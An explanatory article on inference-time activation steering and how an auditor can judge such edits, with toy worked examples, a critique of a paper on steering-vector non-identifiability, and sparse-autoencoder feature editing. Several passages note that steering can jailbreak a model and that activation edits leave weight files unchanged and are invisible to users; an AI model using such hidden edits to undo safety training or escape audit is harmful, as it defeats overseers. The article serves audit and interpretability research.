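# Understanding and auditing edits to an AI model's computation while it runs

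## What an inference-time edit is and what an auditor needs to know about it

A large language model answers a question by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Training sets some of these numbers, called weights, which then stay the same from one question to the next. The model computes the others, called activations, again for each input. An inference-time edit deliberately changes the activations while the model produces an answer, but leaves the weights unchanged ("inference" means running a trained model). For example, someone who wants a model to refuse more often, or to flatter its users less, can add a fixed list of numbers to its activations at one point in the computation, and the answers often shift in the intended direction.

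An engineer can write such an edit in one line of code, but working out what it does to the model is much harder. The people who most need to know are often someone other than the engineer, such as a safety team, a customer, an outside evaluator or a regulator. Here, an auditor is anyone other than the edit's author who must judge its effects.

### How a transformer turns text into an answer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model used in several early editing experiments, each vector has 1,600 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers.

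Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describe the vector at each token position as a shared channel. Each component of each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. If h is the vector that enters a layer, the layer performs two additions:

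h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn stands for attention, the step that moves information between token positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from every position so far. Positions whose keys match the query more closely get larger weights, and the weights sum to one. The head then uses these weights to sum a third set of vectors, the values, and writes the result into the stream. For example, in "The weather in Lisbon today is", a head can carry information about Lisbon to the position of "is", where the model has to produce the next word.

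MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward block. It processes the vector at each position separately, multiplying it by a matrix, applying a nonlinear function to the result, and then multiplying by a second matrix. In the original transformer, the nonlinear function replaces every negative number with zero. Both formulas leave out a normalisation step, which rescales the vector before a component uses it.

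Each component adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token an output score, or logit. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the model picks a token and repeats the process for the next one.

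In a toy model, the stream has three numbers and the vocabulary has three words. The unembedding matrix has the rows (1, 0, 0) for "lovely", (0, −1, 1) for "awful" and (0, 0, 2) for "cloudy". If the final vector is h = (3, 1, 2), multiplying it by each row entry by entry and summing gives "lovely" a score of 3, "awful" 1 and "cloudy" 4. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, giving "cloudy" about 0.71.

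A researcher can do the same multiplication on a vector from the middle of the stack. This technique, called the logit lens, was introduced in 2020 by a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist. It lists the output words that score highest for an internal vector. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model receives the sequence A B C A B, and the lens may show C entering the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and rising to first place by the end. They caution that the words can mislead, because vectors in the middle layers may be organised differently from those the unembedding matrix is suited to. They also note that the lens shows what someone can recover from a vector, which may differ from what the model's later layers use.

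### Three edits on three numbers

The commonest edit is addition. The editor picks a direction v, the steering vector, and a number α, the steering strength, and replaces h with

h + αv

With v = (1, 1, 0) and α = 2, the toy vector (3, 1, 2) becomes (5, 3, 2).

An editor can also remove a direction. The edit measures how much of v is present in h and subtracts exactly that amount:

h − ((h·v) / ‖v‖²) v

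Here h·v, the sum of the entry-by-entry products, is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4, and ‖v‖², the squared length of v, is 2. The edit therefore subtracts 2v and leaves (1, −1, 2), whose product with v is zero. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, write the same operation as x − r rᵀx, which is correct only if r has length one. With the unscaled v above, it would subtract 4v and leave (−1, −3, 2). An auditor who has the vector but doesn't know whether the code rescales it to length one first can't tell which of the two edits took place.

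Replacement, or activation patching, swaps h for the vector from a run of the model on a different input. If that run gave (−1, 3, 0), the new h is (−1, 3, 0). A more limited form swaps only the part that lies along v. The original h contains 2 units of v and the other vector contains 1, so this edit subtracts one v from h, giving (2, 0, 2).

| Edit | Resulting vector | "lovely" | "awful" | "cloudy" |
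|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 2) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Add 2v | (5, 3, 2) | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Remove v | (1, −1, 2) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Replace everything | (−1, 3, 0) | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Replace the part along v | (2, 0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Adding 2v moves "lovely" into first place. We could have predicted this by applying the logit lens to v alone, because v scores 1 for "lovely", −1 for "awful" and 0 for "cloudy", and the edit adds twice those scores. But the prediction is exact only because no layer comes after the edit. Real edits usually go into the middle of the model, with many attention and feed-forward layers still to run.

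### Where a steering vector comes from

The standard recipe compares two sets of prompts. The editor runs the model on prompts that show the wanted behaviour and on prompts that lack it, records the activations at one layer, averages each set, and subtracts:

v = (mean activation on the first set) − (mean activation on the second set)

Suppose two friendly prompts give the activations (4, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 0), with mean (3, 2, 1), and two hostile prompts give (1, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2), with mean (2, 1, 1). The difference between the means is (1, 1, 0), the v used in the examples above. The editor hopes that whatever the two sets have in common cancels, leaving only the intended contrast. An editor can also train a classifier on activations and use its weights as the direction, or take a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features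 from a large dictionary.

How well a steering vector works depends heavily on which activations are averaged to build it. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) kept the edit h + αv fixed and varied only the text and token positions used to build v. It tested three open models of seven to nine billion parameters on behaviours such as mentioning cats, writing with many emoji or refusing. An answer counted as a success if a second model judged that it showed the behaviour and was still readable. Vectors averaged over the tokens of finished answers that showed the behaviour succeeded 19.8% of the time. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, before the model had written anything, succeeded 47.6% of the time. Each condition was scored at its best layer and strength, so poor tuning of one condition is unlikely to explain the gap. Vectors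 with the same name and formula can evidently differ considerably if they are built from different text or token positions.

### From the 2023 papers to present use

Similar methods existed earlier. Researchers working on image generators had shifted internal vectors along a "smile" direction years before, and in 2020 the Plug-and-Play Language Model used a separate classifier to push a language model's activations towards a chosen attribute. Three papers from 2023 shaped the current practice.

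In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make a language model's answers more truthful. They trained a small classifier on each attention head's output in a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model to tell true answers from false ones. Many of the classifiers did no better than chance, but the best was 83.3% accurate. The team then shifted the outputs of the top-scoring heads in the "truthful" direction at every generated token. This raised the share of truthful answers from Alpaca, a related model, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

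*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single pair of prompts could be enough to steer a model. Its method, Activation Addition, runs the model on "Love" and on "Hate", padded to the same number of tokens, and subtracts the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at a chosen layer. It then multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds it to the residual stream while the model processes the user's prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unedited model continued with an insult, while the edited model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." In another test, adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL produced wedding-related words in more than 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without it.

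In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues combined reading a concept from the activations of whole populations of neurons and controlling the model by changing those activations into one programme. They proposed this as a "top-down" alternative to tracing individual neurons and connections, and applied it to honesty, harmlessness, emotion and power-seeking, among other topics. A 2025 survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, still presents the field as two steps, reading and then control.

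By 2026 steering is well established as a research tool but less so in practice. Researchers use it to test whether a direction they have found affects behaviour, and to make models less sycophantic, more honest or harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety training). The same arithmetic can do the opposite, and Nguyen and colleagues use jailbreaking as one of their test cases. Barez and colleagues judge that steering works better as a complement to other changes than as a safety measure on its own, because vectors often lose their effect on inputs unlike those used to produce them. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) observe in *Steer Like the LLM* that steering also tends to work less well than prompting, and they try to close the gap.

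### How edits differ from prompts, filters, probes and weight changes

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's message, such as an instruction not to give medical diagnoses. It also changes activations, but only through the model's ordinary processing of words. Heyman and Vandeputte treat prompting as a kind of activation steering to compare the two, and find that a prompt strongly affects some tokens and barely affects others. Popular steering methods don't reproduce this pattern. An auditor can read a system prompt and form a view, perhaps a wrong one, of what it is meant to do, but can't do the same by reading a steering vector, which is a list of 1,600 or more decimal numbers.

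An inference-time edit changes the computation that produces an answer, while an output filter only blocks the finished text or lets it through. After an edit, the user sees only fluent text, with no sign that anyone intervened.

Probes are the closest to edits, because the same numbers can serve as both. A linear probe multiplies an activation by a set of learned weights to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true, without changing the activation. Li and colleagues first used their classifiers as probes, then edited the model by adding a direction to its activations. A good probe doesn't guarantee a good edit because, as Barez and colleagues stress, an activation can contain a property left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

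Changes to the weights include further training and targeted edits. ROME, a method from 2022, finds the feed-forward block that most strongly carries a given fact and adds a small correction to its output matrix. Such a change stays in the model file, so an auditor with the old and new files can find it by comparing them. An inference-time edit leaves the file unchanged, so the auditor can't detect it this way. The two kinds of change can be mathematically equivalent. Turner and colleagues liken their vectors to "virtual bias terms", and an engineer who adds the same αv at every token could get the same answers by adding αv to a constant already in the preceding feed-forward block. The two still differ in where the change is stored and how easily someone can switch it off, and both differences matter for auditing.

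### Five questions for an auditor

An auditor who meets an edit has five things to find out:

1. What did the author change?
2. What does the changed direction or value stand for?
3. How does the change produce its effect?
4. What else does it change?
5. When does it act?

For the wedding vector, Turner and colleagues state the model (GPT-2-XL), the layer (16), the coefficient (1) and the contrast (the prompt "weddings" against a blank one). They also published their code, so anyone can recompute the vector and repeat the edit. Records this complete are less common than one might expect, partly because strengths have no common unit. Turner and colleagues' coefficient multiplies a raw difference of activations, while Li and colleagues' α is in standard deviations along the direction. A record that gives only "strength 5" could mean either.

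Even the full record doesn't establish what the vector represents. The difference between "weddings" and a blank prompt contains the topic of weddings, but presumably also whatever marks a plural noun or the presence of any word at all. Turner and colleagues found that, over about 500,000 tokens of web text, the words whose probability the vector raised most were mainly about weddings. This is decent evidence that the vector represents the topic, but it came from an experiment on the model's output and couldn't have come from the vector's 1,600 numbers alone.

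How the change produces its effect depends on the layers after it. Suppose a later feed-forward unit in the toy model computes h₁ + h₂ − 5 and outputs zero whenever the result is negative. For the original vector (3, 1, 2) it outputs 0. Adding 0.5v leaves the output at 0, adding v raises it to 1, and adding 2v raises it to 3, so the effect isn't proportional to the size of the edit. A real model has thousands of such units in each layer, and its normalisation step makes the same αv count for less when h is already long. Li and colleagues say they do not claim to understand mechanistically what their edit does to the model's representations. Barez and colleagues make the more general point that a successful edit may affect several features at once or use a pathway nobody intended, so success shows that the edit has a causal influence but not how it works.

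An edit can have side effects because directions overlap. Suppose another direction, u = (0, 1, 1), tracks how formal the text is. The original vector has a product of 3 with u. Adding 2v to make the text friendlier raises that product to 5, because u and v overlap. Whether this noticeably changes the text depends on the later layers, so the edit needs to be tested on behaviours it wasn't meant to change. When Turner and colleagues steered the model OPT away from toxic text, its toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but its disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8. Barez and colleagues propose a specificity score, which divides the size of the effect on the target behaviour by the summed sizes of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. The score covers only the controls the tester included, so an edit can score highly and still have side effects on other behaviours.

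The formula h + αv doesn't specify when the edit is applied. Turner and colleagues add their vector at some token positions of the prompt. Li and colleagues apply theirs at each new token of the answer, and Ye and colleagues also edit only during generation. These are different interventions even if v and α are identical. An author can describe the rule for a fixed edit in a sentence, but the auditor still has to find out on which requests it changes the answer. Other edits compute their strength from the current activations, as Heyman and Vandeputte's does for each token, so even a perfect record of what the edit did during one answer isn't enough to predict what it will do during the next.

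## Whether a steering vector has a single meaning

Researchers usually name a steering vector after the prompts that produced it, so a vector made by contrasting honest and dishonest prompts is called an "honesty" vector. If adding it makes the model's answers more truthful, they tend to treat the name as confirmed. But the effect can't confirm the name if many quite different vectors also produce it, because it would be equally good evidence for the names we might give them.

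Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors are not identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if any two different values of it would lead to different observations in at least one case. They claim that for any steering vector, infinitely many others pointing in different directions produce the same output. An ICLR 2026 workshop accepted the paper. Its conclusion matters a great deal for auditing, but the proof has a gap and the experiments are weaker than they first look.

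### The null-space argument

The argument starts from small edits. If an edit is small enough, each output word's score changes almost in proportion to it. Let o(h) be the list of scores that the model produces from an activation h. The Jacobian J is a table with one row for every word in the vocabulary and one column for every number in h, and each entry gives the rate at which that word's score changes as that number changes. Then

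o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

The null space of J is the set of vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Adding one of these to the steering vector leaves the approximate scores as they were:

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

The same goes for v + 5v₀ or v − 100v₀, so a single null direction gives an infinite family of equivalent vectors.

We can see this in the toy model from the previous section if we cut its vocabulary to "lovely" and "awful". No layers follow the edit, so J is the unembedding matrix, whose rows are (1, 0, 0) for "lovely" and (0, −1, 1) for "awful". The friendly vector v = (1, 1, 0) raises "lovely" by 1 and lowers "awful" by 1. The formality direction u = (0, 1, 1) changes neither score, since −1 + 1 = 0. The sum v + u = (1, 2, 1) therefore has the same effect as v, and nobody could tell from the two scores whether the engineer had added friendliness alone or both friendliness and formality.

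Two vectors that are interchangeable for steering can still, when used as probes, give different readings of what the model is currently representing. On the activation (3, 1, 2), for example, v gives a reading of 4 and v + u gives a reading of 7.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's second argument relies on rewriting the model. If we multiply every activation at one layer by an invertible matrix A and undo this in the next layer's weights, Av does in the rewritten model what v did in the original. They concede that nobody can exploit this in a frozen model. An auditor has one fixed set of weights, so the rewriting is a bit like converting a length from 1 metre to 3.28 feet. Their case therefore depends on the null-space argument.

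### Whether a real model has a null space

The toy example is ambiguous because it has fewer words than dimensions, and the paper's own illustration, a 2-by-3 matrix, has the same shape. Restoring "cloudy", with its row (0, 0, 2), removes the ambiguity, because v doesn't change the score of "cloudy" while v + u raises it by 2. The model then has three words and three dimensions, and its only null vector is zero.

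Real language models have many more words than dimensions, typically about 50,000 and 4,000 according to Venkatesh and Kurapath. So the rank of J, which is the number of independent directions that the scores respond to, can be as high as 4,000, and at that rank J has no null space. They acknowledge this maximum in their appendix, but their formal assumptions only require a rank of at least 1. Their proof therefore also needs the premise that the rank is less than the number of dimensions, which they expect but don't prove.

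Their reason is that the effective rank is low. This measure counts only directions whose influence exceeds some small fraction of the strongest direction's, such as one ten-thousandth. Models plausibly respond strongly to a few directions and weakly to most, but a large enough steering strength can make the weak responses visible. A low effective rank therefore gives us a family of vectors with similar effects over a limited range of strengths, but it doesn't guarantee identical outputs at every strength.

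The paper reports a rank of 57 out of 4,096 dimensions for one model and 139 out of 2,048 for another, or about 71 and 14 invisible directions for each visible one. These ranks come from the models' activations over 200 prompts, not from J. Activations show where a model's vectors usually lie, not which directions affect its later layers. Also, if each prompt contributes one vector, 200 prompts can't give a rank above 200 for any model.

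Under the paper's definition, two steering vectors are equivalent only if they produce the same output on every prompt, but for an edit in the middle of a model, J differs from one prompt to the next. Suppose that on a second prompt the two-word toy's row for "awful" becomes (0, −1, 2). Now v lowers "awful" by 1 and v + u leaves it unchanged, so the two vectors have different effects on this prompt even though they had the same effect on the first. The null direction is now (0, 2, 1), and no direction is null for both prompts.

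A direction goes undetected on a set of prompts only if it lies in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian, so adding a prompt can shrink the set of undetected directions but never enlarge it. Venkatesh and Kurapath state this correctly, but they then assume that all prompts share a null space, and their illustration assigns the same 139 visible dimensions to each prompt. They are right that no amount of output data would reveal a shared null direction, if one exists. Whether one exists is an empirical question, which computing the Jacobian on a large and varied set of prompts could largely settle.

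Even that would cover only the effect on the next word. Attention at later positions reads from the edited position, so a direction with no effect on the next word could still affect the one after it.

### What the experiments measured

Venkatesh and Kurapath edited a middle layer in each of two open models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The current version of their paper covers five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they built a steering vector v from contrasting prompts, such as a request for a professional email about quarterly performance and a request for a text to a friend about the same quarter. They generated some text with v and some with v plus a random direction at right angles to v, then used a classifier to score both sets for the trait.

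They compared the scores with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two means by the standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. The mean d was 0.119 for one model and 0.131 for the other. They also built vectors with two extraction methods. The cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction), but the measured effects were similar.

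How striking these results are depends on how large the added direction was relative to v. It had length one, but the paper doesn't state the length of v. If v had length 10, the addition would have turned it by less than six degrees, and similar text would be unsurprising. An earlier version of the paper scaled the addition so that the sum kept roughly the length of v. Because adding a vector at right angles to v increases its length, the addition can be at most about 14% as long as v if the sum is to stay within 1% of v's length. This test therefore also compares v with a vector close to it.

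The comparison of extraction methods avoids this problem because those vectors point in different directions. But it leaves open whether v itself had much effect. If neither vector moves a classifier's score, their effects will be similar.

The earlier version gives some reason to worry about this. It scored three traits, mainly by counting marker words, and also tested random orthogonal directions without v. These had between 95.6% and 101.5% of v's measured "efficacy". The paper presents this as evidence of equivalence, but under its own theory a null direction should do nothing when added alone. The simplest explanation is that the ratio compares raw scores rather than changes from the unsteered model. If unsteered text already scored 0.9 for formality, and v and a random direction both left it there, the ratio would be 100%. The reported differences in formality do imply scores of around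 0.9 out of 1, and the results table doesn't show how far v moved them.

Two more results from the earlier version support the same conclusion. It predicted a high correlation between the scores under v and under the perturbed vector, but with ten random directions per trait the correlations were only 0.02 to 0.41. Random variation in the generated text may account for some of this. The earlier version also repeated the comparison on ordinary prompts, new topics, new genres and safety-related prompts. Across 24 combinations of model, trait and kind of prompt, d ranged from 0.21 to 0.63, so every value exceeded the threshold of 0.2, and seven exceeded 0.5. These results are at least as easy to read as equivalence breaking down, though the earlier version describes them as equivalence that survives a change of prompts.

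A further test, which I find the most informative because it doesn't depend on scoring text, compared the next-word scores directly.

The paper measured how much the scores changed when it added a direction orthogonal to v and of the same length. It divided this change by the distance between the scores under v and under a random vector of that length. A null direction would give a ratio of 0. The six ratios ran from 0.49 to 0.90, and the paper counts anything below 1 as support for its claim. But two vectors of equal length at right angles are √2 times that length apart, so a model that responded equally to every direction, and so had no null space, would give a ratio of about 1/√2, or 0.71, close to the six ratios' average of 0.70.

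Trait classifiers can also miss differences. In the full toy model, w = (1, −1, 0) is at right angles to v. Both vectors raise "lovely" by 1, but v lowers "awful" by 1 while w raises it by 1. A classifier that detects only "lovely" would score them the same. Similarly, two vectors could match on all five trait scores while producing texts that differ in accuracy, length or refusal rate.

The toy example also shows that a weaker claim holds without any null space. Vectors can share a useful component, or feed the same circuit in later layers, and differ in everything else. A trait score therefore can't establish which vector produced it, which is already a problem for an auditor who has to judge whether a vector's name is accurate.

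### How the source prompts enter the vector

If behaviour doesn't settle what a vector means, the prompts used to build it may not either, because contrasting prompts rarely differ in only one respect. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which studies how to construct such contrasts automatically, lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as further differences that can end up in the vector.

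In the toy model, the friendly mean was (3, 2, 1) and the hostile mean was (2, 1, 1). Suppose the friendly prompts also happened to be more formal, which added u to each of their activations. The friendly mean becomes (3, 3, 2) and the difference becomes (1, 2, 1), or v + u. The engineer would still call this difference "friendly", and a test that covered only "lovely" and "awful" would not reveal the problem.

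Ye and colleagues measured something similar in real models. Vectors built just before an answer still outperformed vectors averaged over finished answers, by 20 to 29 percentage points, when they chose the layers and strength on one set of questions and tested on another. Their explanation is that the first kind of vector reflects what the model is about to do, while the second mostly reflects what the text already contains.

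To check this, they used tasks such as giving the antonym of a word, which are complete once the answer appears. Vectors from just before the answer steered the model far better than vectors from text that included it. They also averaged vectors over prompts and finished answers together, then removed the component along an "about to do it" direction. Success fell from 52.7% to 33.4% in Qwen, from 52.1% to 30.5% in Gemma and from 23.1% to 14.9% in Llama. So a vector named "emoji" can mix the presence of emoji in the text with a readiness to write more of them. An "honesty" vector could presumably mix signals that the model has been told to be honest, has just read true statements, and is about to make one.

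Steering vectors can also pick up the prompt's formatting. For the concept "dog", one of Ye and colleagues' prompts contained an instruction to write about dogs, three worked examples, a new question, and an answer that broke off at "I feel less stressed with my". They compared the activation at the last word with the activation from the new question and unfinished answer alone, which had nothing to do with dogs. The two activations were often very similar. They then subtracted the second from the first, a method they call tail subtraction, and compared the resulting vectors with plain averages and with the usual contrast against opposite or neutral prompts.

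| Model | Cosine between full prompt and tail alone | Success, plain average | Success, usual contrast | Success, tail subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.77 | 28.8% | 60.1% | 86.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 16.8% | 34.8% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 40.6% | 58.4% | 72.5% |

The cosines show that much of a plain average has little relation to the concept it is named for, and the gains suggest that removing the shared part helps. But tail subtraction doesn't guarantee that only the concept remains. The full prompt has an instruction and three examples that the tail lacks, so even when subtraction raises the success rate, the difference may also include the effect of having any instruction or earlier conversation turns.

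### What might fix a unique direction

One way to get a unique vector is to choose, by convention, the shortest of all the vectors with the same linear effect. There is exactly one, and we can find it by removing the null-space component from any of them. In the two-word toy example, both v and v + u reduce to (1, 0.5, −0.5). Two auditors who followed this convention would get the same vector, but the convention wouldn't help them work out what it means.

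Other constraints concern how concepts vary. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, an abstract of the same work in the ICLR 2026 listings, lists statistical independence and sparsity among the relevant structural assumptions. Independence means that the concept varies separately from everything else. An editor can try to arrange this by writing friendly and hostile prompts in both formal and casual versions, in equal numbers, so that formality contributes equally to both means and cancels out. This works only for differences the editor has thought of. Independent component analysis looks for directions that vary independently in the data, without a list of differences to control for, but it depends on the underlying factors being independent, and factors such as honesty and politeness may well not be.

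*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, in which only a few directions from a large set are active at once, to separate the intended concept from noise in the example prompts. It reports better steering success on difficult concepts. As with tail subtraction, better steering is some evidence that the noise was removed, but it doesn't show that the remaining vector represents the concept it is named after.

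A third option is invariance, which keeps only directions whose effect holds across different kinds of prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath mention all three approaches but leave open whether any of them recovers a unique direction in practice. Each approach would return a direction even if its assumption were false, so anyone relying on one needs separate evidence that the model satisfies that assumption, such as a second vector that a different author built from new prompts and that points the same way.

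## Edits built from named features

An engineer who can't tell what a steering vector represents can instead build the edit from a dictionary of directions that someone has already named. The edit is then an instruction such as "set 'formal language' to 5", which an auditor can at least read. How much the auditor learns from it depends on how much of the activation the dictionary captures and on whether the auditor can predict the edit's effect from the name.

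### An activation as a sum of features

Most of these dictionaries come from sparse autoencoders, which have an encoder and a decoder. For each feature j, the encoder multiplies the activation x by a learned set of weights, adds an offset and replaces a negative result with zero. This gives aⱼ, the amount of the feature. The decoder stores a direction vⱼ for each feature and a constant vector b, and adds them up to rebuild the activation. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction that uses few features at once. The reconstruction is never exact, so the full equation has a leftover term:

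x = Σ aⱼvⱼ + b + error

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) say that dictionaries typically have 16,000 to 65,000 features for small models and up to 16 million for large ones. Three features are enough to show how an edit works in the toy model. Let b be (0, 0, 1), and let x be the usual activation (3, 1, 2).

| Label | Direction v | Amount a (zero if negative) | Amount in (3, 1, 2) |
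|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | (1, 1, 0) | 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 2 |
| formal | (0, 1, 1) | 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 2 | 0 |
| weather | (0, 0, 1) | x₃ − 1 | 1 |

The reconstruction is 2(1, 1, 0) + 1(0, 0, 1) + (0, 0, 1) = (2, 2, 2), which leaves an error of (1, −1, 0). Suppose the engineer sets "friendly" to 4 and leaves the other features unchanged. The code that writes the result into the model can either drop the error or add it back.

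| Vector that goes back into the model | Value | "lovely" | "awful" | "cloudy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (3, 1, 2) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Reconstruction, no edit | (2, 2, 2) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| "friendly" = 4, error dropped | (4, 4, 2) | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| "friendly" = 4, error added back | (5, 3, 2) | 5 | −1 | 4 |

Dropping the error changes the scores of "lovely" and "awful" even when no feature is edited. Adding it back gives (5, 3, 2), the same result as adding 2v in the first section. In general, an edit that keeps the error replaces x with x + (new amount − old amount)vⱼ, so its steering strength depends on the input. Setting "friendly" to 4 does nothing on a prompt where it is already 4, and adds 4v where it is 0.

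Keeping the error also keeps whatever the dictionary missed, so an engineer who sets a feature to zero to remove a concept will leave behind any part of that concept that is in the error. Because the directions overlap, editing one feature can also change the value of another. If an auditor runs the encoder again on (5, 3, 2), "friendly" has the intended value of 4, but "formal" is now 0.5.

In real models the error can be large. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream made the model predict the next word about as poorly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate extrapolates from scaling curves, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that converting prediction quality into computing power is hard to do well. Still, the estimate suggests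 that an auditor should ask for a control run with the autoencoder inserted and no feature changed.

### Labels describe inputs, but edits change outputs

After training, features have numbers but no names. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly, and a language model usually identifies what those passages have in common. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, from the company Goodfire, describes an automated pipeline that labelled features of Llama-3-8B so that people could edit them. Another model can check a label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text.

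A feature's label often fits the examples that activate it most strongly but fits weaker activations less well. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 guide for outsiders, explains that a feature labelled "God" might also activate on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to the label. It adds that different teams mapping the same model got different maps. Average scores for a whole dictionary don't help much here, because they often fail to distinguish features that reflect something the model learned from features that an autoencoder would also find in a network with random weights.

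Even a perfect label of this kind describes only the inputs that activate the feature. An auditor also needs to know how the feature affects the output, because an edit forces it to a value whatever the input is. In the toy model, "formal" might be an excellent description of the text that activates the second feature. But raising that feature adds the formality direction from the previous section, which affects only the score of "cloudy", so an auditor couldn't have predicted from the label that the model would talk more about clouds.

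A feature page on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists the output tokens that one layer-8 feature most promotes, among them "liness", "cleaner", "se", "clean", "slate" and "linen". Several of these look like continuations of the word "clean", as in "cleanliness", "cleanse" and "clean slate". If the passages that activate the feature contain the word "clean", then "the word clean" is a fair input label, but raising the feature in a sentence about taxes could push the model towards "liness" even where "clean" doesn't precede it. The list is also only a prediction, because it is computed from the feature's own direction, as with the logit lens, and later layers may change the result.

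Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, scored features separately for how well they capture patterns in the input and how clearly they affect the output. Features rarely scored high on both. When the team discarded features with low output scores, steering improved two- to threefold. Searching feature labels, the obvious way to build a readable edit, therefore tends to turn up features that respond to a concept in the input without causing the model to produce it.

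### Testing an explanation by acting on it

Bhalla and colleagues turned this problem into a test. If a feature stands for references to Paris, raising it should make the model mention Paris more. They called the share of cases where this works the intervention success rate. They also measured how much the probability of related words rose, since a real effect may be too small to change the sampled text.

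One study compared four ways of translating an activation into readable units: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, the tuned lens (a logit lens with an extra learned transformation) and linear probes. The lenses had no way to turn edited readings back into an activation, so the researchers built one from an approximate inverse of the unembedding matrix. For the lenses and autoencoders, they set the chosen unit to a multiple of the largest value in the reading, then decoded the whole reading back into an activation. They compared these methods with ordinary steering vectors and prompts. The tests used GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on 210 open-ended prompts, such as the start of a haiku, where the model could plausibly bring in almost any topic. Llama-3.1-8B rated the coherence of the answers, and the researchers checked its ratings against human raters and a grammar checker.

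Results varied widely between features and between models. The lenses beat autoencoders and probes on simple, concrete topics, but prompting beat all the internal edits when coherence was also counted. Bhalla and colleagues blame labelling errors for much of the autoencoders' poor showing. This is plausible, but their design gives two other reasons. First, their autoencoder edit replaces the activation with a decoded version, which drops the error term, whereas a probe or steering vector adds to the original activation. Because they compare methods at equal distance from the original activation, the autoencoder uses up some of that distance before it changes any feature. Second, their test looks for the named topic in the output, which suits a logit-lens unit, defined as an output word, better than a feature whose label came from inputs.

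AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, gave similar results, as Bhalla and colleagues note. It gave each steering method a concept and an instruction, and a judge model rated whether the answer contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. A method had to do all three to score well, so just repeating the concept wasn't enough. Prompting came first and fine-tuning second, with autoencoder features well behind. Part of the gap arose because AxBench chose those features by their labels. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found that when features were chosen for their effect on the output, autoencoders came close to methods trained on labelled examples.

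The evidence is therefore worse for labels than for features. Some features give good control over a model, but an auditor can't tell which ones from their labels.

### Reading someone else's vector through a dictionary

An auditor may also want to use a dictionary on an edit that somebody else made, by feeding the steering vector to the encoder and reading off the features. The previous section described a vector (1, 2, 1) that mixed friendliness with formality because of badly matched prompts. For this vector, the toy encoder outputs 1.5 units of "friendly" and nothing else. It misses the formality because the amount is too small to overcome the offset of −2, which was set in training for complete activations rather than for the differences between them. For an anti-friendliness vector, (−1, −1, 0), every amount is negative, so the encoder replaces them all with zero and the edit appears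 to the auditor to have no content.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can Sparse Autoencoders Be Used to Decompose and Interpret Steering Vectors?*, found both problems in practice. Steering vectors don't resemble the activations that autoencoders are trained on, and they often contain meaningful negative amounts of a feature, which the encoder can't represent.

Encoding the activation before and after the edit and subtracting the readings helps show what changed. For (3, 1, 2), adding (1, 2, 1) gives (4, 3, 3), and the readings rise by 1.5 for "friendly", 1 for "formal" and 1 for "weather". The formality now shows up. The "weather" reading also rises, though nobody added a weather component, because the encoder's weights for "weather" also respond to the formal direction. These differences would also change with the starting activation, so one prompt isn't enough.

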